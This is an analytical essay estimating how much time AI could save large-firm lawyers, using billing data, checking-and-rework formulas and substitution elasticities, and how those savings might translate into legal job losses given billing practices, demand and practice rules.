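Taking on a colleague's tasks can save the company time, unlike working longer to produce something nobody needed before. If a product manager writes code that an engineer would otherwise have written, the manager's week is no shorter, but the company needs less of the engineer's time. A survey of product managers would not show this saving. This is one reason it matters that Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect on hours or earnings for whole workplaces, where such shifts between colleagues would show up.

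*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared time-use diaries from across the American workforce with measures of each occupation's exposure to AI. It found that people in more exposed occupations worked longer and had less leisure. But exposure doesn't show who used AI, and many of these office jobs also moved to working from home during the period. The Danish records are stronger evidence because they follow people who say they use AI. They show no change in hours, though they could miss unpaid work in the evening.

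The largest figures come from activity logs. *AI promised supreme productivity, but it's actually straining workloads for employees* (Burleigh, 2026) reports on an analysis by ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software. ActivTrak compared the computer activity of 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they adopted AI. Time spent on email rose by 104%, on chat and messaging by 145%, and in business management tools by 94%. The average uninterrupted work session became 9% shorter. ActivTrak concluded that "AI does not reduce workloads".

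These increases are too large to be mainly an effect of AI on workload. Time in every category rose by at least 27%. If the categories covered the whole day, someone who used to work eight hours would now be working more than ten, and most of these people surely weren't. More likely, the logs captured more of their work in the second period, or people adopted AI when they moved into busier or more computer-based roles. In Microsoft's randomised experiment, people with Copilot spent less time on email than similar people without it.

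AI also creates new work. According to the Chicago Booth summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), a later version of the Danish study, employers have added responsibilities such as overseeing AI, connecting it to other systems and generating content. Some of this is checking time that already counts towards *c*. The rest, such as choosing a tool, writing rules for its use and training colleagues, doesn't belong to any one task, so a trial that times single tasks leaves it out. A half-hour meeting about the firm's AI policy would use up most of the 48 minutes the lawyer saves on drafting that week.

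Saved time is hard for an employer to recover even when nobody fills it with new work. Fifty lawyers who each save 48 minutes a week save 40 hours in total, as much as one full-time lawyer works. But the firm can employ one fewer lawyer only if it moves that lawyer's work to the others, and much of the saved time probably comes in pieces of a few minutes.

### Early adoption and agents

Someone who expects AI to replace a large share of professional work can accept all these figures but argue that they only reflect past use. Most of the surveys and trials covered people who used chatbots for only a few hours a week, often for the first time. On this view, the weekly saving of 2% will grow quickly.

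The American series supports this to some extent. The share of all work hours saved rose by a third in the year to early 2026. In business and financial occupations, which include accountants, it rose from 1.5% to 3.2%, according to FRED. The share of people using AI at work and the share of hours in which they use it have also been rising, according to the FRED Blog.

How soon the savings become large depends on whether growth is linear or exponential. If the figure for all workers keeps rising by about half a percentage point a year, it will reach 10% around 2040. If it keeps growing by a third each year, it will reach 10% in 2031. Five quarters of data are too few to show which is happening, and the figure fell slightly in one of them.

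Agents could make the curve steeper because they can change all three numbers in the formula. They can do longer tasks, so AI becomes useful for more of the week. Once a firm has set them up to start on new work automatically, nobody has to remember to use them. And a lawyer who gets a finished draft may save more time than one who goes back and forth with a chatbot. If AI became useful for 50% of the week instead of 10%, and firms used it for all of that work instead of 25%, the weekly saving would rise from 2% to 40%, even if the time saved per use stayed at 80%.

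*Parthenon Law* (2026) estimates that an agent system takes roughly ten minutes on legal matters that would take a lawyer an average of 12.6 hours, a speed-up of about 70 times. Neither time was measured, and the comparison makes the common error of leaving out the lawyer's review, even though *Parthenon Law* says that the lawyer's hours now go to legal judgment on the draft. If that review took three hours, the speed-up would be about four times.

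The review could take much longer if the agent often fails. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that in October 2026, Vals AI tested models on the legal AI company Harvey's benchmark of legal agent tasks, which *Parthenon Law* also used. The best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks.

The time such a model could save depends mainly on *w*, the time to repair a failure. With a failure rate of 75%, *c* at 0.2 and *m* at 70, a lawyer who had to redo every failed task from scratch would still need 96% of the original time. But a model can fall short of a full pass by missing a single point. If the average repair took a fifth of the original time, the lawyer would need only 36%. The pass rate is the same in both cases, so a law firm can't tell from the benchmark whether the agent would save it 4% of the time on these matters or 64%.

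## Combining the parts: how much lawyer time could be saved

To estimate how much time AI saves on a whole job, you need to know what share of time it saves on each task and how many hours each task takes. Even then, adding up the hours saved can give the wrong total, because automating one task often changes how long the others take.

Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours reading a set of contracts and ten hours negotiating them. AI does the reading, but the lawyer now knows the contracts less well and needs 16 hours to negotiate. The lawyer saves four hours instead of ten. If AI took over the negotiation too, it would save the remaining 16 hours.

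*Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, finds this pattern in a model where doing one task makes workers better at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks adds little or no output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay productive at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more. The order of the steps also matters, as in the chains that Demirer and colleagues describe.

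*The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance work in organisations, points out that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases take more labour than average. If AI handles 80% of a firm's contracts, but the other 20% take 60% of the hours, AI covers only 40% of the hours.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much the mix of tasks changes when one of them becomes cheaper. For contract review and advice, and for small changes in price:

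σ = percentage rise in (review ÷ advice) / percentage fall in (price of review ÷ price of advice)

If σ is zero, clients want review and advice in fixed proportions, whatever the prices. If σ is one, they respond to cheaper review by buying just enough more to keep its share of their spending the same. If σ is above one, they buy so much more that its share rises.

Economists often combine tasks with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Let *t*ₖ be the share of working time that task *k* takes, and *a*ₖ the number of times faster it becomes with AI. Then:

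overall speed-up = (*t*₁*a*₁^ρ + *t*₂*a*₂^ρ + … + *t*ₙ*a*ₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This version assumes that people spend the same hours on each task as before. If they can move their hours to where they are most useful, σ − 1 replaces ρ. The next table shows both results for a lawyer who does half the week's work five times faster and the rest at the old speed.

| σ | Hours on each task stay the same | Lawyer can move hours |
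|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 1.5 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

When σ is zero and the lawyer can't move hours between tasks, faster review has no benefit, because clients can't use more of it without more advice. If the lawyer can move hours, the speed-up is 1.67, the same as under Amdahl's law. So Amdahl's law describes a lawyer who has to do all the tasks in fixed proportions but can spend the time saved on any of them. The first column also reaches 1.67 at σ = 0.5, but only because the two formulas happen to give the same value there.

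Nobody seems to have measured σ for the tasks in a lawyer's week. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5 for the whole economy in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They trace that value to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations and note that other estimates range from below one to above one.

Results can vary a lot even with a fixed σ. In the three scenarios that Korinek and colleagues model, AI makes US output in 2030 between 1.6% and 32% higher than it would otherwise be. The scenarios differ in how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it and how much it improves each task.

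### Anthropic's revised estimate

In January 2026, Anthropic recalculated its estimate that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. It used a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service, and a million records from its API, through which companies build Claude into their own software. Both samples again gave 1.8 points. The researchers then allowed for tasks that Claude fails at, and for different values of σ within each occupation.

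| Assumptions | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Original method (σ = 1) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failures | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| σ = 0.5, allowing for failures | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| σ = 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Over ten years, 0.6 points a year would add about 6% to output per hour, and 2.6 points would add about 29%. The API figures are more sensitive to σ because companies use the API for a narrower set of tasks. This concentrates the gains in a few tasks, so the remaining tasks limit the whole job more.

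Applying both adjustments together lowers the estimate from 1.8 points to 0.8 for Claude.ai and 0.6 for the API. Subtracting their separate effects from 1.8 would leave only 0.3 for Claude.ai and slightly below zero for the API. That would subtract too much because the adjustments overlap. When other tasks already limit the gain, it matters less that AI sometimes fails at the tasks it speeds up.

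Anthropic's allowance for failures is probably too small. Anthropic multiplies the logarithm of each task's speed-up by Claude's success rate. If Claude makes a task five times faster and succeeds 66% of the time, this method gives a speed-up of 5^0.66, or 2.9. But if each attempt takes a fifth of the original time and the worker has to redo every failure from scratch, the average task takes 0.2 + 0.34 = 0.54 of the original time, a speed-up of 1.9. Anthropic's method makes sense if workers know which parts of a task Claude can do and use it only for those.

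The success rates also depend on how people use the model. In the API data, Claude succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, the trend suggests that the success rate would fall to half at a task length of about 19 hours, perhaps because users break the work into steps and correct mistakes. Both figures cover only tasks that users chose to bring to Claude.

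The cutoff for counting a task is less visible than σ but affects the result more. Anthropic counted a task only if it appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations. A cutoff of 15 would have raised the estimate from 1.8 points to roughly 5, because many more tasks would then count as faster.

Usage has also changed since those conversations. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported a shift from chats to long tasks that agents carry out. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produced one with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took a single prompt. This suggests that agents reduce the time users spend giving instructions, but it doesn't show how long users spend checking the result.

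### When saved time improves the rest of the job

All these calculations treat a task as either finished or unfinished, but professionals can also do a task better or worse. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, where the quality of the overall work is the product of the quality of each task. For example, a brilliant legal argument is worth little if the lawyer files it in the wrong court. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

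In the model, a machine can take over a task at a given quality, and the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be.

Suppose a lawyer splits a 40-hour week equally between research, drafting, strategy and negotiation, and the quality of each is proportional to the time it gets. Set each quality to 1 at the start, so the week's work is worth 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. AI then takes over the research at the same quality. The lawyer now has 13.3 hours for each of the other tasks, which raises their quality to 1.33:

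1 × 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33 = 2.37

In the model, the lawyer still works 40 hours and produces work worth more than twice as much. But a simple exposure index would rate this job as 25% exposed, which might lead a forecaster to conclude that the firm needs a quarter less of the lawyer's time. Gans and Goldfarb therefore argue that averaging exposure across tasks overstates displacement when the tasks are complements. The worker's income can even rise, because automation makes the remaining tasks more valuable.

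Automating one task can raise the quality AI needs to make automating the next worthwhile. In the example, handing research to AI is worthwhile if its quality is above 0.42, because the lawyer then does everything else much better. AI's quality must be above 0.59 to make handing over drafting worthwhile too, because the lawyer would now have more time to draft well. A firm whose AI achieved 0.5 on both tasks would therefore automate only one of them.

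These results depend on how much the extra time improves the work. If quality rose only with the square root of the time spent, the week's work would be worth 1.54 instead of 2.37. If extra time made no difference, the week's work would still be worth 1, and the lawyer would have ten spare hours. A lawyer could probably find many ways to use another three hours on strategy for a complicated merger, but not for a standard lease. Clients also have to notice the improvement and be willing to pay for it.

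In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans applies the model to a remark by Dario Amodei, who said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". A lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents could spend the day understanding clients' goals and testing strategies. But Gans also describes the alternative, in which lawyers have less work and firms need fewer of them.

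The model works best for someone who does every task personally. In a large firm, an associate may do the research while a partner negotiates. If AI takes over the research, it frees the associate's time but not the partner's. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that reorganizing jobs around AI can preserve the top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to include the automated task.

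In Suh and Oh's survey, Korean workers who saved more time didn't report producing more, which gives some reason to doubt that the focus mechanism is strong in ordinary offices. But they may not have counted more careful work as more output.

### When AI can do the last bottleneck task

Bottleneck tasks protect workers only as long as AI can't do them. Under Amdahl's law, AI can make a job at most ten times faster if people must still do 10% of the work, and at most 100 times faster if they must still do 1%. That limit disappears once AI can do the last 1% too.

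Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to a whole economy in this situation. He assumes that AI can eventually do all useful work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. He concludes that AI eventually takes on all bottleneck work, which is work that has to expand for the economy to keep growing. If people did some of this work and AI did the rest, AI's part would keep growing while the human part stayed the same size, so at some point it would be worth using AI for the human part too.

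Before that point, computing power and human skill multiply each other, so more computing makes people more productive. Afterwards they add up:

output = *A* × (computing power + computing power needed to replicate people's work)

Here *A* is the output from one unit of computing power. The formula leaves out any work that only people still do. A worker's wage can't exceed the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. If replicating an hour of a lawyer's work costs $40, an employer won't pay a lawyer $400 for that hour. Restrepo expects wages to stay positive and to be higher on average than before, but expects workers' share of total income to fall towards zero.

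People might keep doing what Restrepo calls supplementary work, which doesn't have to expand for the economy to grow. His examples include crafts, hospitality and judicial work. But the cost of computing limits wages there too, because employers would automate the work if people charged more than the computing needed to do it.

Restrepo assumes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch. That may be right for a client who wants reassurance, but it doesn't remove a lawyer's duty to sign court filings. The model also describes a distant future and gives no date. For a single service, the last bottleneck could disappear much sooner. A company that lets AI approve its standard NDAs without review has already removed that bottleneck for those contracts, even if its lawyers are busier than before with other work.

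### An updated estimate for large law firms

The estimate below is an illustration, and no published study provides it. It combines the billing data in Remus and Levy with the formula for checking and rework, and assumes that clients want the same amount and quality of legal work as before.

The billing categories fall roughly into two groups. Lawyers at the largest firms bill 55.6% of their hours to tasks that mostly involve text: legal analysis and strategy, legal writing, drafting, document review, due diligence, research, and managing documents and cases. They bill 44.2% to interaction: court appearances and preparation, advising clients, investigating facts, negotiation and other communications. (The shares don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

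If AI did all the text work instantly and perfectly, lawyers would still have to do the work that fills the other 44.2% of their hours, so they could work at most 1/0.442, or about 2.3, times faster. Legal analysis and strategy makes up 28.5% of the hours. If lawyers still have to do all of it, AI can help with only 27.1% of the hours, and lawyers could work at most about 1.4 times faster.

AI doesn't work instantly or perfectly, so the estimate also needs a net saving for each hour of text work. Suppose AI works 20 times faster than a lawyer, instructions and checking take a quarter of the original time, and the lawyer has to redo one task in ten from scratch:

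1/*m* + *c* + *e* × *w* = 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4

This leaves a net saving of 60%. That is well above the 12% to 37% that law students typically saved with older tools, but below Anthropic's 80%, which leaves out most of the checking. The fall in hours is then:

0.556 × 0.6 = 33%

If people keep all of the analysis and strategy, AI could save 16% of lawyer time (0.271 × 0.6). The next table shows how this share changes with the net saving and the range of work AI can do.

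| Work AI can do | Share of hours | Ceiling on speed-up | Net saving of 25% | Net saving of 60% | Net saving of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, except analysis and strategy | 27.1% | 1.4 | 7% | 16% | 22% |
| Text, with half of analysis and strategy | 41.4% | 1.7 | 10% | 25% | 33% |
| All text | 55.6% | 2.3 | 14% | 33% | 44% |
| All text and half of interaction | 77.7% | 4.5 | 19% | 47% | 62% |

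If AI saved a net 25% of the time spent on text work, which is typical of the trials, using it for all such work would cut lawyers' total hours by 14%. Remus and Levy's estimate is similar, at 13%, although their assumptions about each task were very different.

The 33% applies only to billed hours. A lawyer who works 48 hours a week and bills 36 of them would save 12 hours, or a quarter of the working week, if AI saved no time on the unbilled work. If the lawyer still did the analysis and strategy without AI, they would save about six hours.

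### Which assumptions matter most

Starting from the 33% estimate, the next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value used | Less favourable value | Fall in hours | More favourable value | Fall in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can do, *s* | 0.556 | 0.271 | 16% | 0.777 | 47% |
| Instructing and checking, *c* | 0.25 | 0.5 | 19% | 0.1 | 42% |
| Failure rate, *e* | 0.1 | 0.3 | 22% | 0.02 | 38% |
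| Time to redo a failure, *w* | 1 | 2 | 28% | 0.5 | 36% |
| AI's speed, *m* | 20 | 5 | 25% | 420 | 36% |
| Time spent on interaction | Unchanged | 10% longer | 29% | 10% shorter | 38% |
| Share of text work done with AI | 100% | 25% | 8% | – | – |

Raising AI's speed multiplier from 20 to 420, the figure from the contract-review contest, would increase the saving by less than three percentage points. Halving the checking time from 0.25 to 0.125 would increase it by about seven points.

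*The Last Human Gate* warns that the failure rate has to reflect how long the failed tasks take. If AI fails at one task in ten, but those tasks take three times as long as the average, redoing them takes as much time as redoing 30% of tasks of average length. Hours would then fall by 22% instead of 33%. In law, it seems quite likely that failed tasks take longer than average, because the unusual contracts that software gets wrong also take lawyers the longest.

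How much time could be saved also depends heavily on what lawyers do when they bill time to legal analysis and strategy. Remus and Levy describe it as using legal judgement to evaluate a situation and plan accordingly. Even in 2017, they thought software could do some of this work. It could often predict judges' decisions better than people could, though it did poorly with juries, and lawyers still had to interpret the predictions and advise the client. Expert systems, which lead users through a fixed set of questions, could handle narrow problems. One had helped British drivers overturn at least 160,000 parking tickets.

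The category also includes some research and reading, so AI can probably help with part of it, but a lawyer is unlikely to hand over all of it and only check the result. Splitting the category in half gives a fall in hours of about 25%, which is probably a more sensible central figure than 16% or 33%, though nobody has measured the split.

The other categories also mix text work with interaction. Case administration counts as text here, but it includes supervising junior lawyers. Court appearances and preparation count as interaction, even though preparing for a hearing involves a lot of reading and writing. If half of that category were text work, hours would fall by 38% instead of 33%.

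Text work takes up 54.2% of billed hours for associates in their first two years, 56.0% for more senior associates and 55.5% for partners, so a net saving of 60% on that work would save all three groups about a third of their time. If lawyers keep doing analysis and strategy themselves, the new associates would save 18% and the partners 15%. Lawyers at smaller firms would save 37% of their time if analysis and strategy are included and 21% if they are not. This is a little more than at the largest firms, mainly because lawyers at smaller firms spend more time on legal writing.

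Only some of these inputs come from measurements:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Share of hours in each billing category | Measured, from invoices for 2012 to early 2015 |
| Which categories count as text | Judgement |
| Speed, checking time, failures and rework | Assumed; trials measured smaller net savings with older tools |
| Use of AI for all text work | Assumed; surveys find that people use it for much less |
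| Amount and quality of legal work | Assumed to stay the same |
| Time spent on interaction | Assumed to stay the same |

The age of the invoices is partly an advantage, since a time study done after people adopt AI understates *s*. But lawyers' work may have changed since 2015 for reasons other than AI.

Assuming the same quality also rules out the focus mechanism. If lawyers spend a third of the time they save on strategy and clients, their hours fall by 22% instead of 33%, and clients get better work. Whether firms then employ fewer lawyers depends on how much more legal work clients want.

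AI users expect *s* to rise quickly. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. These were regular users, though, and roughly 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Law firms could get much better evidence about their own work with little effort by having lawyers record, for a few weeks, how much of their analysis and strategy time they spend reading, writing and deciding.

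## From hours saved to legal jobs lost

Saving lawyers time doesn't necessarily reduce the number of people who do legal work. In the year to July 2026, while many lawyers were using AI to work faster, employment in US legal services rose 1.8% to 1,245,200, according to Mehta's *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone*. Jobs disappear only if demand for legal work grows more slowly than the amount each lawyer can produce.

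### Converting hours into jobs

The conversion is a subtraction:

growth in employment ≈ growth in demand for legal work − growth in output per lawyer

Converting hours saved into jobs lost assumes that lawyers keep working the same hours. Firms could absorb a 10% time saving without cutting jobs if they let a 48-hour week shrink to 43 hours.

If AI cuts the hours per matter by 30%, near the top of the 16–33% range estimated for the largest firms, each lawyer can handle 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as many matters. Output per lawyer then grows by 3.6% a year if the change takes ten years, 7.4% if it takes five, and 12.6% if it takes three. Even the ten-year rate is higher than the 2.5% a year that Remus and Levy expected.

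The other half of the subtraction depends on the price elasticity of demand, η, which is roughly the percentage by which clients increase the work they buy when its price falls by 1%. If hourly rates stay the same, a matter that takes 30% fewer hours costs 30% less, and:

employment after *T* years = employment now × 0.7^(1 − η) × (1 + *g*)^*T*

Here *g* is the yearly employment growth that would have happened without AI. The table uses 0.5% because LawFuel's *How Many Lawyers Are in the US?* reports that the number of US lawyers grew by 5.6% over the past decade. The elasticities are invented.

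| Time the 30% cut takes | No response to price (η = 0) | Weak response (η = 0.3) | Strong response (η = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | −29% (−10.8% a year) | −21% (−7.5% a year) | +9% (+2.9% a year) |
| 5 years | −28% (−6.4% a year) | −20% (−4.4% a year) | +10% (+1.9% a year) |
| 10 years | −26% (−3.0% a year) | −18% (−2.0% a year) | +13% (+1.2% a year) |

In the ten-year case with a weak response, for example, demand grows by 1.6% a year and output per lawyer by 3.6%, so employment falls by about 2% a year. The speed of the change barely affects the total number of jobs lost, but it determines whether firms can shrink by not replacing people who leave. If the elasticity is above one, clients buy so much more work that employment grows instead.

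Demand for some kinds of legal work probably responds to price much more than demand for others. A company won't buy a competitor because its lawyers have become cheaper, but someone who has put off making a will might do it. For the big corporate matters in the invoices Remus and Levy studied, the weak response seems more realistic.

### Hourly billing and pressure from clients

Strong demand growth in response to lower prices helps lawyers only if clients pay less. Associates at the largest US firms charged an average of $798 an hour in 2026, 33% more than in 2023, according to Human Resources Director's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* (2026). If hours per matter fell by 30% while rates rose by another 33%, the price per matter would be 0.7 × 1.33 = 0.93 times its earlier level. With an elasticity of 1.2, employment would then fall by 24%, before any underlying growth.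 If rates stayed the same, employment would rise by 7%.

If AI saves time, firms that bill by the hour have good reason to raise their rates. A matter that takes an associate 100 hours brings in $79,800 at $798 an hour. If AI cuts it to 70 hours, the firm bills $55,860 at that rate, and it would have to charge $1,140 an hour to make up the difference. It could also keep the old rate and do more work on the matter. Under a fixed fee of $79,800, the firm gets the same amount whether the work takes 100 hours or 70, so it has reason to cut hours. Moving from hourly billing to fixed fees would therefore probably speed up the use of AI and the loss of jobs.

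Some large clients are pressing law firms to pass on savings from AI. *Human Resources Director*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in September 2026 that Goldman Sachs had asked its law firms how much time AI was saving them and expected a share of the savings. Citigroup had begun asking firms to explain their savings when they bid for work. Morgan Stanley planned to move most of its outside legal work to competitive bidding and arrangements such as fixed fees by the end of the year. The banks benefit from arguing that AI has made legal work cheaper, so their statements are poor evidence of how much time it saves, though better evidence of what firms will have to offer to keep the work.

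Gretta Rusanow, who advises law firms at Citi, had not yet seen a firm-wide shift away from hourly billing. She expected firms to charge fixed fees for routine work and keep billing by the hour for complex work. If that happens, jobs based on routine work will be lost first.

Clients can also take work away from law firms. *The AI Restructuring*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, describes companies that are rebuilding themselves around AI and changing who does their legal work. If a bank's legal department uses AI to review contracts it used to send to law firms, those firms lose the hours even if they never adopt AI.

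### Why legal outcomes may not get cheaper

*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) distinguishes the outputs of legal work, such as briefs and contracts, from the outcomes clients want, such as a favourable settlement. AI can lower the cost of a brief without lowering the cost of winning, because winning depends on doing better than the other side, which has AI too. Both sides may file more motions, check more precedents and ask for more documents.

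This adds a term to the conversion:

hours of legal work = number of matters × work per matter × hours per unit of work

If AI cuts the hours needed for each unit of work by 30% and both sides respond by doing 43% more work on each case, total hours don't change. Clients pay as much as before for the same chance of winning, and no lawyers lose their jobs. If both sides do 20% more work instead, total hours fall by 16%.

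The main precedent is discovery. Searching digital files is much faster than reading paper, but digitisation also created far more files to search. Lawyers on one side could raise the other's costs by requesting too much, and the other side could bury the useful documents among thousands of irrelevant ones. Curl and colleagues cite figures from Fortune 200 companies, whose average spending on large lawsuits rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. A trade association for defence lawyers estimated that the parties produced over a thousand pages in discovery for every page they showed at trial.

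Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to say how much of this was due to digitisation. Higher spending didn't necessarily mean more jobs at law firms, because cheaper contract lawyers had taken over much of the document review.

The arms race has limits. Judges can hear only so many cases, and may respond to longer filings by taking more time or delegating more of the reading. In a deal, lawyers and their clients still have to understand what they're signing. Some work, such as most estate planning, has no opponent, and Curl and colleagues exclude it from their argument.

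The argument is also weaker when only one side has a lawyer. If a tenant or debtor who used to face a company alone can get competent help from AI, the gap between the sides narrows, even if the company uses AI too.

### Practice rules and unmet need

US states prohibit people without a licence from practising law, which generally includes applying the law to someone's particular circumstances. These rules were written for people, and it is unclear how they apply to AI. Companies that offer AI legal help may face fines or even criminal charges, which can keep them out of the market. Lawyers who use AI risk being held responsible for its mistakes, so they still spend a lot of time checking its work.

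Curl and colleagues describe Upsolve, a nonprofit that trained volunteers to help people in New York respond to debt collection lawsuits. The state's form is mostly boxes to tick, but one of them asks about "laches", a defence based on the other side having waited too long. Upsolve sued to protect its volunteers from the rules against the unauthorised practice of law. A federal judge sided with Upsolve, but an appeals court threw out the ruling because the judge had applied the wrong legal test. LegalZoom, which automates legal paperwork, has faced lawsuits over unauthorised practice since 2011 and had to change its business model to settle one of them.

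Most states also restrict who can own a law firm or share its fees. A 2017 Clio study cited by Curl and colleagues found that lawyers did 2.3 hours of billable work a day and collected payment for 1.6. Their clients paid $260 an hour on average, but the lawyers earned the equivalent of $25 to $40 an hour once the time they spent finding clients, running the office and chasing payments was included. Gillian Hadfield argues that large companies could handle those tasks centrally and offer legal help for $30 to $50 an hour if the ownership rules allowed it.

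Limits on unlicensed practice protect lawyers' jobs from AI that serves clients directly. But rules on who can own law firms may reduce the number of those jobs, because they keep prices too high for many people who need legal help.

This unmet need is certainly large, but meeting it may not require many lawyers. That would weaken a common argument against large job losses, which is that the need could absorb the time AI saves. By 2013, US courts were receiving about 4 million debt collection lawsuits a year, and more than 70% of defendants lose because they never respond. If a lawyer spent three hours on each of those 2.8 million cases, and worked 1,600 hours a year on them, the work would employ about 5,250 lawyers. That is 0.6% of the 864,800 lawyer jobs that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Lawyers*, the official US job profile, lists for 2024. If AI drafted the response and the lawyer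 checked it in 20 minutes, the work would employ fewer than 600. Debt is only one area of need, and family and housing cases take longer, but the more time AI saves on each case, the fewer lawyers are needed to handle them all.

Changes in the law may affect demand for legal services more than prices do. *Legislation, Regulation and Litigation* (Reshef and Slattery, 2026) finds that legal services grew from 0.53% to 1.15% of US private-sector employment between 1970 and 1990, while lawyers' relative wages rose by 60%. It attributes this mainly to new statutes and regulations, not to technology. These laws covered more areas of life, left a lot of uncertainty about how they applied, and encouraged private lawsuits by making the losing side pay the winner's legal fees.

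That growth in the employment share works out at 3.9% a year, about enough to offset a 30% cut in hours spread over ten years. But the share was fairly stable for the 120 years before that growth and has been roughly stable in the 35 years since. Forecasters who expect demand to make up for AI are therefore predicting a kind of growth that has happened once since 1850.

### Forecasts and their assumptions

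Forecasts of AI's effect on professional work differ in what they predict and when. Two of the best known from company leaders are Dario Amodei's warning to Axios about entry-level jobs and Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman's prediction to the *Financial Times* about office tasks. The official US projections come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of specialists and people with strong forecasting records. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) gives its authors' own estimates.

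| Forecaster and date | Prediction | What it assumes or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | Employers adopt AI about as fast as it improves |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI will fully automate most tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office workers in 12 to 18 months | Leaves open what happens to the jobs |
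| Amodei, May 2026 | If AI does 90% of a job, people do the other 10% | Demand grows enough to fill their time |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation by 2050 (median expert) or 2047 (median superforecaster) | It happens this century; leaves open when employers would use it |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, August 2026 | Legal employment grows about as fast as the 3.5% average for all jobs from 2025 to 2035 | Technology advances at its historical pace |
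| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A 35–65% chance, depending on the author, that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | AI speeds up AI research; no major deliberate slowdown |

None of these predictions comes from multiplying AI's speed by its running hours to get a number of workers. The AI Futures Project does use an estimated speed-up, but only of AI research, to predict when better AI will arrive. Amodei describes millions of fast AI copies, which is a multiplier, but the Axios interview included no calculation linking it to the prediction about half of entry-level jobs.

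Amodei's 2025 warning would require rapid productivity growth in law. If demand stayed the same, output per junior lawyer would have to grow by about 15% a year to halve junior jobs in five years, or double to halve them in one. Only the most optimistic of the combinations estimated for the largest firms cuts hours by more than half.

His 2026 remark, though it sounds more reassuring, depends on a large increase in demand. When each worker can produce ten times as much, employment holds up only if clients want ten times as much work, or if the remaining 10% expands to fill the day. Gans points out that better service can attract people who previously went without it, and cites the history of bank tellers after cash machines spread, but a tenfold increase in legal work would still be extraordinary.

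The official projections have changed little from year to year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) projected growth of 5.2% for lawyers and 1.2% for paralegals from 2023 to 2033. A year later, the bureau projected 4% for lawyers, and its *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* projected almost no growth for paralegals, with 600 jobs added to 376,200 by 2034. The bureau named AI as one reason for the paralegal projection. Legal secretaries had the worst outlook, with a projected fall of 6% in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends 43-6012.00*. The Professions Cloud's *Will AI Replace Lawyers?* (2026) puts projected growth for lawyers at 5% from 2025 to 2035.

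These figures are of very little use for predicting what would happen if AI improved quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than in the past. It also assumes full employment in the final year, so if AI made every industry more productive at the same rate, the projections would show higher output and the same number of jobs. The method can show AI moving work between occupations but not reducing overall employment.

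The Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts its employment projections for some occupations to account for AI, but only conservatively and when it finds convincing evidence. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists legal services among the areas with the most changes.

In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics began sorting occupations into four categories of AI exposure. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* states that a category is not a forecast of job losses or an estimate of how many workers AI could replace. The categories draw on five sources, all of which treat a job as a set of independent parts. The three theoretical sources also assume AI no better than what was available in mid-2023.

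The Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project differ by about 20 years in their forecasts of when *s* will approach one for most professional work. Even when *s* is close to one, the number of lawyers would depend on who may practise law, who must sign legal documents, and whether clients want a human lawyer.

### Employment, hours and fees in 2025 and 2026

Legal employment was still growing in late 2026. Law360's *Legal Sector Jobs Spike With Work 'Churning Right Along'* reported 5,100 new jobs in June, the largest monthly increase in more than two years. Law360's *Legal Sector Adds 2K Jobs, For 6th Straight Month Of Growth* reported about 2,000 more in September. The sector gained 21,700 jobs over the year to July.

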